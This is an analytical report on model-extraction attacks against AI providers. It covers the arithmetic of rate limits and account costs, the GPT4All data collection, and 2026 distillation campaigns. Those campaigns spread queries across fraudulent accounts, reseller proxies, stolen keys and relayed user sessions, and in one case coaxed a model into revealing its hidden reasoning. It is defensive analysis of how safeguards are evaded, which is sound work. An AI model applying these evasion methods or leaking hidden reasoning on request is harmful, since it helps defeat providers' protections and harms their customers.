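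Much of an account's price comes from phone verification. In the same study, sellers asked $0.45 to $1.50 for a Facebook account with a verified phone number and $0.10 for one without. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a later set of slides by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, put phone-verified accounts at 10 to 100 times the price of others. By comparison, paying people to solve a thousand CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups, cost $0.70.

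The price of a phone-verified account also depends on how strictly the provider checks phone numbers. Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014), in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and examined a random sample of 300,000 more. Market prices fell by 30 to 40% while sellers could pass the check with free internet phone numbers, and stayed down until Google penalised verifications from the carriers that sellers abused most.

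None of these studies priced an API account at an AI company. Such an account also needs a payment method, which probably makes it more expensive than a text message, and an attacker may lose unspent credit when the provider closes it. The $20 in the example is therefore a guess, and the SMS prices are better treated as a lower bound. The next table shows the cost of the accounts as a multiple of the query bill for a range of account prices. It uses the harshest case in the example, in which the attacker uses up 1,000 accounts to collect a million short answers.

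| Model | Query bill | Accounts at $0.26 | Accounts at $4.93 | Accounts at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $21,600 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $5,400 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 3.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $270 | 0.96 | 18 | 74 |

If a US phone verification were the only obstacle to opening an account, limiting each account to 1,000 queries a day and closing it after one day would add only 1% to the cost of copying answers from the most expensive models, or about 0.1% for long answers. The same measures could make copying a cheap model many times more expensive, but cheap models are less worth copying.

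### The floor set by legitimate customers

A provider can't lower r at will, because honest customers work under the same limit. If the heaviest of them needs H queries a day, r must be at least H, so an attacker needs at most Q / (H D) accounts. Suppose a retailer's support assistant answers 100,000 questions a day through a single organisation. A uniform limit high enough for the retailer would let an attacker collect a million answers in ten days with one account.

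The large companies design around this floor. Anthropic describes its limits as meant to prevent abuse "while minimizing impact on common customer usage patterns". OpenAI offers separate capacity plans to enterprises whose traffic regularly grows faster than its ordinary rules allow. Moving these customers to separate plans lowers H for everyone else. Tiers also lower H for new customers, because the lowest tier's limit only has to suit the heaviest user among them.

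Even so, honest customers run into low limits. In April 2026 a developer complained on Google's forum, in the post *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, that the $250 monthly cap of the first paid tier had blocked image generation for a live product. The developer had spent $226.97 in 20 days, or about $11 a day, and reported having already met the conditions for the next tier. A cap can therefore stop a legitimate business's product even when the business is spending little, though one complaint can't establish how often this happens.

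A provider can get somewhat below the floor by treating the limit as a trigger for review. OpenAI advises businesses that build products on its models to set a usage limit for each end user and consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it. If a provider has 10,000 customers and 99.5% of them never reach the limit, staff would have 50 to review. The attacker's r is then the level that passes without review, which can be much lower than H.

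### When a limit does protect a model

The formulas point to three situations in which a limit protects a model.

Rate limits work best for a specialised service that its customers use lightly. For example, a company might sell a model for reading medical scans to 40 clinics, none of which sends more than 50 scans a day. With r = 50, one account would need 200 days to send 10,000 queries, which is roughly the low end of what attacks on image classifiers need. To finish in a month, the attacker would have to pose as seven clinics, and a company with 40 customers would probably notice seven new ones whose buyers its staff had never met.

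Expensive accounts can protect a busier service. If a copy is worth V to the attacker, extraction stops paying when Q (c + a/(r L)) exceeds V. Solving for the cost of an account gives

a > r L × (V/Q − c).

If V is $100,000 and the query budget and price are those in the example, an account that yields 1,000 queries before it closes has to cost the attacker more than $90 to make the attack unprofitable. An account that yields 50,000 queries, or 10,000 a day for five days, has to cost more than $4,500. Phone verification at the prices above would not raise the cost even to $90, but a signed contract or a thorough check of the customer's business might.

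An attacker's best alternative to copying also limits V. Wang and colleagues found that an undefended text classifier built on a language model could be copied with 5% as many examples as its owner had used for training. If someone starting from scratch would need as many examples as the owner did, copying is cheaper as long as a query costs less than 20 times as much as a labelled example from elsewhere. If a labelled example costs 10 cents, the break-even price is $2 a query. If each account allows 1,000 queries at one cent each, an account would have to cost $1,990 to remove the advantage of copying.

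In the third situation, the provider replaces the model before the attacker has finished copying it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 came about ten weeks later, so a copy of Fable 5.1 that took 100 days to collect would have been out of date before it was finished. Anthropic reports that version 5.1 scores 17.9% and version 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI completes real freelance projects to a professional standard.

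That protection disappears once the attacker has enough accounts. If each account is limited to 1,000 queries a day, an attacker needs 15 accounts to make a million queries within 70 days. If the limit is 10,000, two accounts are enough. Old versions also stay on sale after new ones arrive. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a launch date of 8 September 2026 and a minimum availability of one year, although OpenAI already sells GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker can finish copying the old version, or switch to the new one and keep the answers already collected.

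### Is delay worth anything?

OWASP's advice reflects the view that a rate limit should slow an attack long enough for somebody to notice it. A sceptic could argue that the delay is worthless, because the attacker still gets the copy, and an answer collected in March trains a student model as well as one collected in January.

Delay matters when models age as fast as they did in 2026. Suppose the finished copy would be worth $100,000 today and loses half its value every 70 days. A copy that is ready after 100 days is worth about $37,000, and one that is ready after five days about $95,000. But the attacker can cut the wait from 100 days to five by buying 19 more accounts for $380. A limit therefore costs an attacker either the value lost by waiting or the price of the accounts that make waiting unnecessary, whichever is smaller. When accounts are cheap, the provider can't count on the limit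 to cause a delay.

More accounts shorten an attack on the calendar, but they don't reduce the total number of days that accounts spend collecting. One account working for 100 days and twenty working for five both come to 100 account-days. In general the total is Q/r, whatever N is. If a provider has a fixed chance p of catching an account on each day it is active, the chance that it catches none of them is

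(1 − p)^(Q/r).

If an account has a 2% chance of being caught on each day it is used, an attacker who needs 100 account-days at a limit of 10,000 queries a day has about a 13% chance of finishing without losing an account. With a limit of 1,000, the same attack takes 1,000 account-days and that chance is practically zero. The provider can expect to catch about 20 accounts instead of two, and each one may lead to others that share a payment card or a pattern of questions.

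This argument for delay depends on p staying the same when the limit falls. An account that sends 1,000 queries a day probably attracts less attention than one that sends 10,000. If p fell in proportion to r, the provider would catch about two accounts under either limit. The lower limit helps detection if the provider looks for signs that don't depend on volume, such as the content of an account's queries or its resemblance to other accounts.

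## The GPT4All project's million queries in one week

The GPT4All project of March 2023 provides a real example of data collection on which to try these formulas, because its developers published the number of queries, the dates and the bill. Nomic AI, a company that makes software for exploring large data sets, trained a chatbot on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI has since replaced that month's limits and prices, and both models are far behind those of 2026.

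### From a million answers to a chatbot

Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, in *GPT4All*, the project's first technical report, say they collected roughly one million prompt-response pairs between 20 and 26 March 2023. They took the prompts from three public data sets:

- part of OIG, a set of instructions for chat assistants published by the non-profit LAION
- a random sample of programming questions from the website Stack Overflow
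- a sample of P3, in which the BigScience research project had turned academic data sets into prompts

The team then cleaned the pairs with Atlas, Nomic's tool for drawing a map with similar texts close together. They first removed every pair in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to respond or had returned malformed output, leaving 806,199. Then they dropped all of P3, because many of its prompts had produced one-word answers and its pairs formed large clumps of near-duplicates on the map. That left 437,605 examples, so the team had paid for about 2.3 queries for each one it used. The notes released with the code, *gpt4all* (2023), and the blogger Willison (2023), in *29th March 2023*, both give a figure of about 800,000 examples, the count before the team removed P3.

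The student was LLaMA 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, whose weights had leaked online earlier that month. Anand and colleagues trained it with four passes through the examples, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. The final training run took about eight hours on eight GPUs and cost $100. Including failed runs, the team spent $800 on GPUs and $500 on OpenAI's API, and worked for about four days.

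### Could one account have done it?

A million queries in seven days is about 143,000 a day, or 99 a minute. Whether a single account could have kept up that pace also depends on the length of the queries, which can be estimated from the price. OpenAI's launch announcement from the start of March 2023, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, listed a price of $0.002 per 1,000 tokens. The team's $500 therefore bought 250 million tokens, or about 250 per query for prompt and answer together. At 99 queries a minute, the team used about 25,000 tokens a minute.

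Copies of OpenAI's documentation show the limits that applied that week. *What's the ChatGPT API?*, a post by the blogger freedragon (2023), reproduced OpenAI's FAQ about the new API on 24 March, in the middle of the collection. Its figures match those in OpenAI's *速率限制* ("rate limits"), an undated copy of the company's guide for developers. The last two columns of the table assume 250 tokens per query.

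| Account | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Queries the tokens allow per minute | Time for a million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trial | 20 | 40,000 | 160 | 35 days |
| Paying, first 48 hours | 60 | 60,000 | 240 | 12 days, if these limits continued |
| Paying, after 48 hours | 3,500 | 90,000 | 360 | 46 hours |

One account that had been paying for more than two days could have collected all the responses in under two days. The token limit would have been the main constraint, since the request limit of 3,500 a minute would have allowed a million queries in less than five hours. The project took a week and used a little more than a quarter of the tokens one such account was allowed in that time.

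A new paying account would also have been fast enough. It could have sent 172,800 queries in its first 48 hours, when the request limit was the tighter one, and the rest in another 38 hours, for a total of about three and a half days.

The weak point in this calculation is how OpenAI counted tokens. *Rate limit error Tier 2 Account Rate Limit Issues with gpt-3.5-turbo*, a later post on the company's forum, describes a customer's requests being repeatedly refused under a limit of 80,000 tokens a minute, although the usage shown in the account seemed too low to reach it. This can happen when a server counts the longest answer a request could get instead of the actual answer. If OpenAI had counted the model's maximum of 4,096 tokens for every request, one account could have sent only 22 requests a minute and would have needed a month to send the million queries. It could have finished within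 the week if OpenAI counted no more than about 900 tokens per query.

### The spending cap

The monthly spending cap was usually $120, according to OpenAI's help page *Why am I getting an error message stating that I've reached my usage limit?*. The page is undated, but customers were still applying to exceed $120 in early April 2023, so that cap probably applied when the GPT4All project collected its data.

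The usual monthly cap of $120 covered 60 million tokens, enough for 240,000 queries of average length. At the project's pace, an account with that cap would have stopped after about 40 hours with less than a quarter of the data. The cap would have stopped it well before either of the per-minute limits did. To spend $500 in one month, the team needed either a higher cap or at least five accounts with the usual one.

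A higher spending cap was not hard to get. In *URGENT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer named Fahad complained about waiting for an answer to a request to raise the cap from $120 to $1,000. An OpenAI employee replied that the company usually processed such requests in less than one business day, and Fahad soon got the increase. Others in the thread described longer waits. OpenAI asked for evidence of need before raising the per-minute limits and warned that this could take seven to ten days, but the GPT4All collection fitted within the standard limits.

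The number of queries allowed under the cap also depended on the price, which OpenAI had just cut. GPT-3.5 Turbo cost a tenth as much as its earlier GPT-3.5 models. At the old price, the same collection would have cost $5,000, and $120 would have bought only 24,000 queries. A bill like Nomic's would be far below the cap in OpenAI's current top tier.

### Keys and accounts

Anand and colleagues do not state how many API keys, accounts or organisations they used in the first report, the follow-up on their second model, or a retrospective from later in 2023 (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023, *GPT4All*), which has the same main title as the first report. They also do not mention a raised spending cap or any requests that OpenAI refused. In the retrospective they complain of severe rate limits, but those applied to GPT-4 on ChatGPT's website, and they did not collect their data there.

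Extra keys would have made no difference, because OpenAI already applied its limits to the whole organisation, according to a copy of its guide that another blogger, 솔웅 (2023), posted in *Guide* on 5 March. The published facts fit one account with an approved increase and several accounts with the usual cap equally well.

### What the case is evidence of

The GPT4All figures suggest that a rate limit designed for paying customers can let one customer collect a whole training set without evading the limit. This is arguably a worse problem for the provider than attackers spreading their queries across accounts, and the figures do not prove that attackers defeat rate limits that way.

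OpenAI had to allow for much heavier users than Nomic, whose traffic was unremarkable by comparison. In the launch announcement, OpenAI recommended dedicated computing capacity to developers who used more than about 450 million tokens a day. A customer at that level would have taken about 13 hours to use as many tokens as the entire GPT4All collection.

A rate limit strict enough to slow the collection substantially would have ruined the service. If OpenAI had held every paying customer to the 60 requests a minute it allowed new ones, the collection would have taken less than five days longer. To stretch it to a year, OpenAI would have had to allow fewer than two requests a minute, about a tenth of what it gave free-trial users.

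Rate limits do even less to prevent the collection of smaller datasets. Stanford's Alpaca, a similar chatbot released shortly before GPT4All, was trained on 52,000 examples generated with an earlier OpenAI model. One account could collect that many in 43 hours at the free-trial rate of 20 a minute, and they would cost $26 if their average length matched GPT4All's.

A provider can use the GPT4All case to check the size of its limits, but needs other evidence to judge how they perform against someone trying to avoid them. Nobody outside the project knows whether it used more than one account, so the case doesn't show how well a limit works against many colluding accounts. It is also a poor test of OpenAI's ability to detect extraction. Anand and colleagues mention no attempt by the company to stop them, and had little reason to hide, since they published their methods and data within days.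 OpenAI had also just stopped reviewing developers' applications before launch, a change it attributed to better automated monitoring.

### How good the copy was

The developers first tested the chatbot using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a reference text. GPT4All predicted the reference answers to a published set of instructions better than a version of Alpaca did. Anand and colleagues called this evaluation "in no way exhaustive". It compared two student models with each other, so it did not measure how close either came to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

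The retrospective includes a more informative comparison, which averages scores over seven tests of common-sense reasoning and general knowledge. The table lists each chatbot beside the model it was built on. GPT4All-J and GPT4All-Snoozy are Nomic's two later models.

| Chatbot | Starting model | Examples | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4All | LLaMA 7B | 437,605 | 61.0 | 60.3 |
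| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT4All-J, first version | GPT-J | about 800,000 | 58.4 | 58.2 |
| GPT4All-Snoozy | LLaMA 13B | 739,259 | 63.0 | 65.3 |

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 75.7 on the same tests. Anand and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5 Turbo itself, but OpenAI had said that early users switched to it from text-davinci-003 with only small changes to their prompts.

On these seven tests, the million queries brought GPT4All no closer to OpenAI's models. It did slightly better than plain LLaMA on two, the same on one, and worse on four, by at most 2.2 points. Alpaca scored higher with about an eighth as many examples. Snoozy improved on its starting model, but it was larger and was also trained on data that Databricks had collected for its Dolly chatbot, so the gain can't be attributed to OpenAI's answers alone.

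Most users noticed things the tests did not measure. Meta released LLaMA as a model that continued text, but after Nomic's training it answered questions and followed instructions. A compressed 3.9-gigabyte version ran on an ordinary laptop without sending anything to an outside company. Willison called it the easiest way at the time to run this kind of chatbot on one's own computer, though the developers noted that the full version, which needed a GPU, performed much better.

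When users asked for a poem or a story, the model also tended to discuss how it would write one rather than writing it. In *GPT4All-J*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues tried to fix this by adding creative prompts built from fill-in-the-blank templates, and they report that the new model wrote poems, songs and plays more competently. By then the project had spent about $800 on OpenAI's API. These results fit the earlier finding that imitation passes on a chatbot's style more readily than its general ability. A week of queries within OpenAI's limits was enough to build a useful product, but not a substitute for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

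### OpenAI's terms and the later project

In its terms of use dated 14 March 2023, OpenAI (2023) required customers to comply with its rate limits and barred them from opening extra accounts to collect free credits. Customers could gather output automatically through the API, so sending a million queries did not in itself break the terms, but they could not use the output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

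Anand and colleagues described this rule more narrowly in both of the project's 2023 technical reports, writing that the terms prohibited models that compete "commercially" with OpenAI. The rule itself does not include that word. The difference matters because a free chatbot can draw users away from a paid one without earning anything. Nomic released the first model for research only and prohibited commercial use, which Meta's licence for LLaMA already ruled out.

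That position became harder to maintain with GPT4All-J. Users wanted a model they could put into products, so Nomic switched to GPT-J, a free model whose licence allowed commercial use, and released the result for any use. The training data still came largely from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anand and colleagues repeated their sentence about OpenAI's terms. They did not try to settle the legal question of whether a small free chatbot "competed" with OpenAI.

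OpenAI could suspend or close an account that broke its terms, but closing Nomic's would not have recovered the answers. Nomic had published all of them, including the P3 pairs it did not use, for anyone to train on. OpenAI's later *Business terms* keep the ban on competing models and also prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks".

GPT4All's code collected more than 20,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, in one week. The project soon moved away from copying. After Snoozy, the team saw that organisations with far more money were releasing open models, and decided to make those models easy to run instead of training its own. By August 2023, GPT4All was a free program that supported more than 35 models, most of them made by others, and its desktop application had more than 50,000 monthly users.

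## How attackers spread queries across keys, accounts and services

Nomic published its methods within days, so it had little reason to disguise its million queries. The Chinese companies that US developers accused in 2026 of copying their models could not work so openly, because Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax sent more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) made similar accusations against seven Chinese labs and attributed more than 151 million queries in three months to one of them, Alibaba.

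A rate limit can hold back an attacker only if the provider adds up all the attacker's queries. Attackers therefore spread their queries across keys, accounts and companies so that no single count gets large. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many users to get around a limit.

### Keys, accounts and cloud platforms

Creating several API keys in one organisation helps an attacker get around a rate limit only if the limit applies to each key separately. The three large companies don't count usage per key, and they can see that the keys share an owner and a bill. None of the campaigns described here relied on extra keys alone.

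Keys are more useful to an attacker when they belong to different accounts. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes software that puts many keys behind a single address. The attacker's programs can then use all the keys as if they belonged to one large account, while each real account carries only part of the traffic.

Each additional account brings its own rate limit and spending cap, but it may also have details in common with the others. DeepSeek's part of the February case involved more than 150,000 exchanges, and Anthropic saw accounts that behaved identically, sent traffic in a coordinated rhythm and shared payment methods. Alibaba took more care, reaching Claude through household internet connections and using disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. These precautions leave a provider with fewer shared details to link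 the accounts, although a large group of new customers who all take them is itself unusual.

Google's researchers have also seen hacking groups they link to China try to automate account registration and use free trials to cover their costs. Automation lowers the cost of an account (a in the formula for the cost of a query), and free trials lower the price of a query (c).

OpenAI reported the thinnest spread of queries across users. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 24 and 25 July 2026 the company observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one extraction pattern, an average of four prompts per user over two days. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company says it fully stopped the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators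 manipulated the model into repeating its hidden reasoning, which providers withhold or summarise, in visible answers. Most of the campaigns against Claude also sought hidden reasoning. No usable service could set a rate limit low enough to catch two prompts a day, so OpenAI had to recognise the campaign by what the prompts had in common.

Attackers can also split their queries between a developer's own API and cloud platforms. Anthropic sells Claude through its own API and through cloud companies, which have their own customers and limits. The proxy networks in the February case used both. Moonshot alone used hundreds of accounts of various types, and the variety made it harder for Anthropic to see that they belonged to one operation.

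The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe a third route, through aggregators, in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. Aggregators offer many companies' models through one connection, and the agencies write that some automatically obscure who sent a request. The advisory also describes software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

The same prompts may then turn up at several companies, but each company sees only its own share. A provider that sells access without keeping records can lose sight of even that share. In a biology case from May 2026, Anthropic found a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions access to Claude and hid the content of their requests by using a service that retained no data. The researchers wanted help with their work, and Anthropic does not accuse the platform of extraction.

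### Shared subscriptions and stolen keys

A subscription gives one person use of a model for a flat monthly fee, so the API's price per token and its spending caps don't apply. The three agencies write that Chinese AI companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Once the fee is paid, queries cost nothing extra until the account reaches the plan's usage limit. Each additional query therefore lowers the average cost per query, which gives the attacker a reason to run every subscription near its maximum. This heavy use is also the main sign of the practice, and the agencies advise providers to look for it. They do not say how many subscriptions the companies bought.

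An attacker with a stolen API key uses an established customer's limits and leaves that customer with the bill. Suppose the key belongs to an organisation in Anthropic's Scale tier, with a spending cap of $200,000 a month. At the prices worked out earlier, the cap covers about 9 million short answers from Claude Fable 5.2, and the output limit would let the attacker collect them in about four days. That key could replace hundreds of new accounts with $500 caps.

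When attackers use a stolen key, the victim's traffic changes and the victim has good reason to complain about the bill. Even so, Anthropic describes a stolen key that criminals used for roughly three weeks in 2026, to break into other organisations rather than to train a model. The company also reports that the proxy services behind extraction campaigns often use keys stolen from legitimate businesses, but it does not say how much of the traffic came through those keys.

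### Reseller proxies

Most of the reported campaigns went through reseller proxies, services that sell access to a model through accounts they control. The US agencies call them "transfer stations". A lab that buys from a reseller doesn't have to open accounts or replace banned ones. The provider sees the reseller's accounts, often in a permitted country, and may never see the lab.

In the February case, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed extraction queries with unrelated customers' requests, which served as cover traffic. Khilar found that cover traffic can raise an attacker's query budget, but this happens only if the attacker sends the extra queries and trains on them. In this case, other customers sent and paid for the cover requests.

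A reseller can also put many customers behind one account. Anthropic traced one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account was created shortly before use with a randomly generated email address, and its operators logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. Such shared infrastructure is the most useful trace of a reseller, and Google's researchers also recommend analysing resellers' network data.

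Resellers are also used for purposes other than model extraction. In two weeks of April 2026, a China-based company that ran fake dating profiles used resellers and throwaway organisations to send about 2.36 million messages through Claude. It aimed to deceive dating-app users, and Anthropic does not accuse it of training a model.

Several labs may use the same reseller. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Closing a shared account can disrupt more than one campaign, but the overlap makes it harder to count each lab's accounts.

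### Relaying real users' requests

Some labs got their queries from their own customers. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded requests from customers of its Kimi models to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

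DeepSeek did the same more selectively. It looked for users who reached its models through coding tools made by other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and forwarded some of their requests to Claude Opus. Anthropic attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, but does not say what share came from users.

Xiaomi answered its users with its own MiMo models, saved the sessions and later replayed them through Claude. It sent more than 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days in March and April. Most of this traffic began when a free trial of a new MiMo model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to gather developers' sessions, though the timing alone can't prove this.

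Relaying users' requests gets around checks on content as well as limits on volume, because each request comes from a real person with a real task. A student model may learn less from these requests than from carefully chosen ones. In Khilar's test, a small model trained on real users' messages learned much less mathematics than one trained only on mathematics problems. The disadvantage is probably smaller for a lab that forwards only coding sessions.

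User data can reveal that an account is a relay, because one small customer's account would not normally carry private information from many unrelated people. The forwarded sessions contained names, email addresses and company information from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. One engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise exposed working passwords and internal code while using what appeared to be Kimi.

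### Buying transcripts

A lab can also buy answers that others have collected. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors, according to Anthropic. The conversations came from other companies' applications or routing services, which logged their users' exchanges with Claude and sold them.

No rate limit applies to the buyer, because the provider already answered the queries and counted them under other names. The sale does not appear in the provider's records. Anthropic noticed SenseTime at least partly because the company also used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs.

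According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own or any other Chinese model. Anthropic infers from this selection that the service existed to collect users' exchanges for training, but gives no number of exchanges.

### How much each account sent

Published figures allow an estimate of daily traffic per account for six cases. The figures for Alibaba from April to June come from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June, as Euronext reported. The OpenAI figures come from Johnson, and the rest come from Anthropic's September report.

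| Campaign | Period | Queries | Accounts | Queries per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against OpenAI | 2 days in July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |
| Moonshot's relay | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 13 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Zhipu | 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
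| Alibaba at its peak | 1 day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 850 |

Zhipu, which sells its GLM models abroad under the name Z.ai, might belong at the bottom. The 770,609 exchanges passed through the part of its system that cleaned up Claude's reasoning for training. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to the company over the same period. If all of them went through the 273 accounts, each account averaged about 1,100 a day.

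All of these rates are far below the published limits. An account that sends 850 queries a day sends about one every 100 seconds. Anthropic's Start tier allows 200 short answers a minute for Fable, so the account could have sent the whole day's queries in just over four minutes. To restrict Moonshot's relay, a limit would have to be under six queries a day, which would make the service useless to almost every customer.

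The spending cap comes closer to limiting these accounts. At Fable 5.2's prices, 850 short answers a day would cost about $18, and an account would reach the Start tier's $500 cap in 27 days. With answers of 5,000 tokens, it would reach the cap in three days. These comparisons are rough because Alibaba copied Opus models at other prices, the limits may have been different in the summer, and Anthropic has not published which tiers the accounts were in or how many were subscriptions.

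Averages can hide very uneven use. If a tenth of Alibaba's 3,500 accounts had sent 90% of the peak traffic, those 350 would have sent about 7,700 queries a day each and the others fewer than 100. In the February figures, the three labs together averaged about 670 exchanges per account over the whole campaign, but Moonshot sent more than 3.4 million through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each.

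An average over several weeks also doesn't show how long each account was active. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges come to about 1,150 per account. An account could have sent them at 26 a day for 45 days, or at 850 a day for less than a day and a half before Anthropic closed it. A lower rate limit might affect the short-lived accounts but not the slow ones. Only Anthropic has the data to tell which pattern better describes the campaign.

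### Alibaba's second pool of accounts

Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second, which was already set up.

The ban did cost the attackers some money. Replacing 5,000 accounts would cost $100,000 at the illustrative price of $20 each, but only $1,300 at 26 cents each, the average price of a US phone verification. By comparison, 151 million short answers would cost about $3.3 million at Fable 5.2's prices. Attackers who use stolen cards or keys avoid part of that bill, so accounts may be a larger share of what they spend.

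Other attackers also recovered quickly. Just Security writes that when Anthropic banned accounts in the earlier campaigns, new ones replaced them within hours. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Speed matters because a campaign of this size takes so little time. At Alibaba's peak rate, 800,000 exchanges would take less than six and a half hours. DeepSeek used that many examples to distil R1 into its student models. The comparison somewhat overstates how fast an attacker can collect training examples. Alibaba was after long programming tasks, among other things, and a model may need many exchanges to complete one, so Alibaba probably collected far fewer finished examples than exchanges.

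Anthropic's two counts of Alibaba's exchanges could both be right. In a June letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, and in September it counted more than 151 million between May and July. The periods overlap by five weeks, so the totals should not be added. If the September figure includes the traffic in the June letter, between 122 and 151 million exchanges remain for the eight weeks after 5 June. That is 2.2 to 2.7 million a day, which is below the daily peak of nearly 3 million.

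But it would mean that Alibaba stayed close to its peak for two months, after averaging 640,000 a day in the spring. Either the campaign grew about fourfold after Anthropic reported it to the Senate, or Anthropic later recognised traffic from May and early June that it had missed, or both. Anthropic does not explain the difference.

The account numbers are harder to compare. The letter's figure of almost 25,000 probably counts every account that took part over six weeks, including those Anthropic closed. The September report gives the size of the first pool but not of the second, and covers only the "main" pools. A provider that takes "3,500 accounts" or "5,000 accounts" as the size of the whole operation could underestimate it several times over.

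### Disputes over who was responsible

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that own the models and from the US government. A provider can observe its own traffic and accounts directly, so its counts deserve more trust than its conclusions about who sent the queries. But the counts are also imperfect, because resellers mix different customers' requests and not every exchange produces training data. Zhipu, for example, used most of its 3 million exchanges to clean up answers it already had.

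Anthropic described its evidence for the February accusations in general terms. It matched internet addresses, technical details of the requests and shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It says it traced these details to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched them to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. The link to specific employees would be strong evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the records an outsider would need to check it.

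OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. The 15,000 suspicious users are therefore an upper estimate of one campaign's size, and may belong to several campaigns. OpenAI declined to give more information "for security reasons", and Johnson notes that it offered no technical evidence.

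OpenAI had separately accused DeepSeek in February of using "obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences, in a memo to US lawmakers described in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). This supports Anthropic's account of DeepSeek because a second company reported similar conduct from its own records, although both companies compete with DeepSeek.

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and say that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied US models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot copied, although OpenAI lets anyone download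 that model. These errors are a reason not to treat the advisory as independent proof of every detail, though they don't refute the main accusation.

The accused have said little about the specific figures. Alibaba did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the June letter. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, contains the fullest criticism. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian argues that distillation is common in the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors.

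Tian is right that distillation is common, and Fortune (2026) also asked where illicit copying ends and standard practice begins. But this argument doesn't cover the fraudulent accounts, because a company can consider training on another model's answers legitimate and still have no good explanation for thousands of false identities.

The sceptics have a stronger point about motive. Anthropic used its February report to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and Osmonbekov (2026) connected the dispute with Alibaba to the company's plans for a stock listing. But publicising extraction could also hurt the company, because investors may be less willing to pay for a model if they learn that rivals can copy it cheaply.

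Extraction attempts also come from outside China. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world. One campaign of more than 100,000 prompts tried to copy the reasoning of Gemini, Google's model, in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack as it happened and reduced the risk. The company did not name the attacker or give the number of accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the queries were spread.

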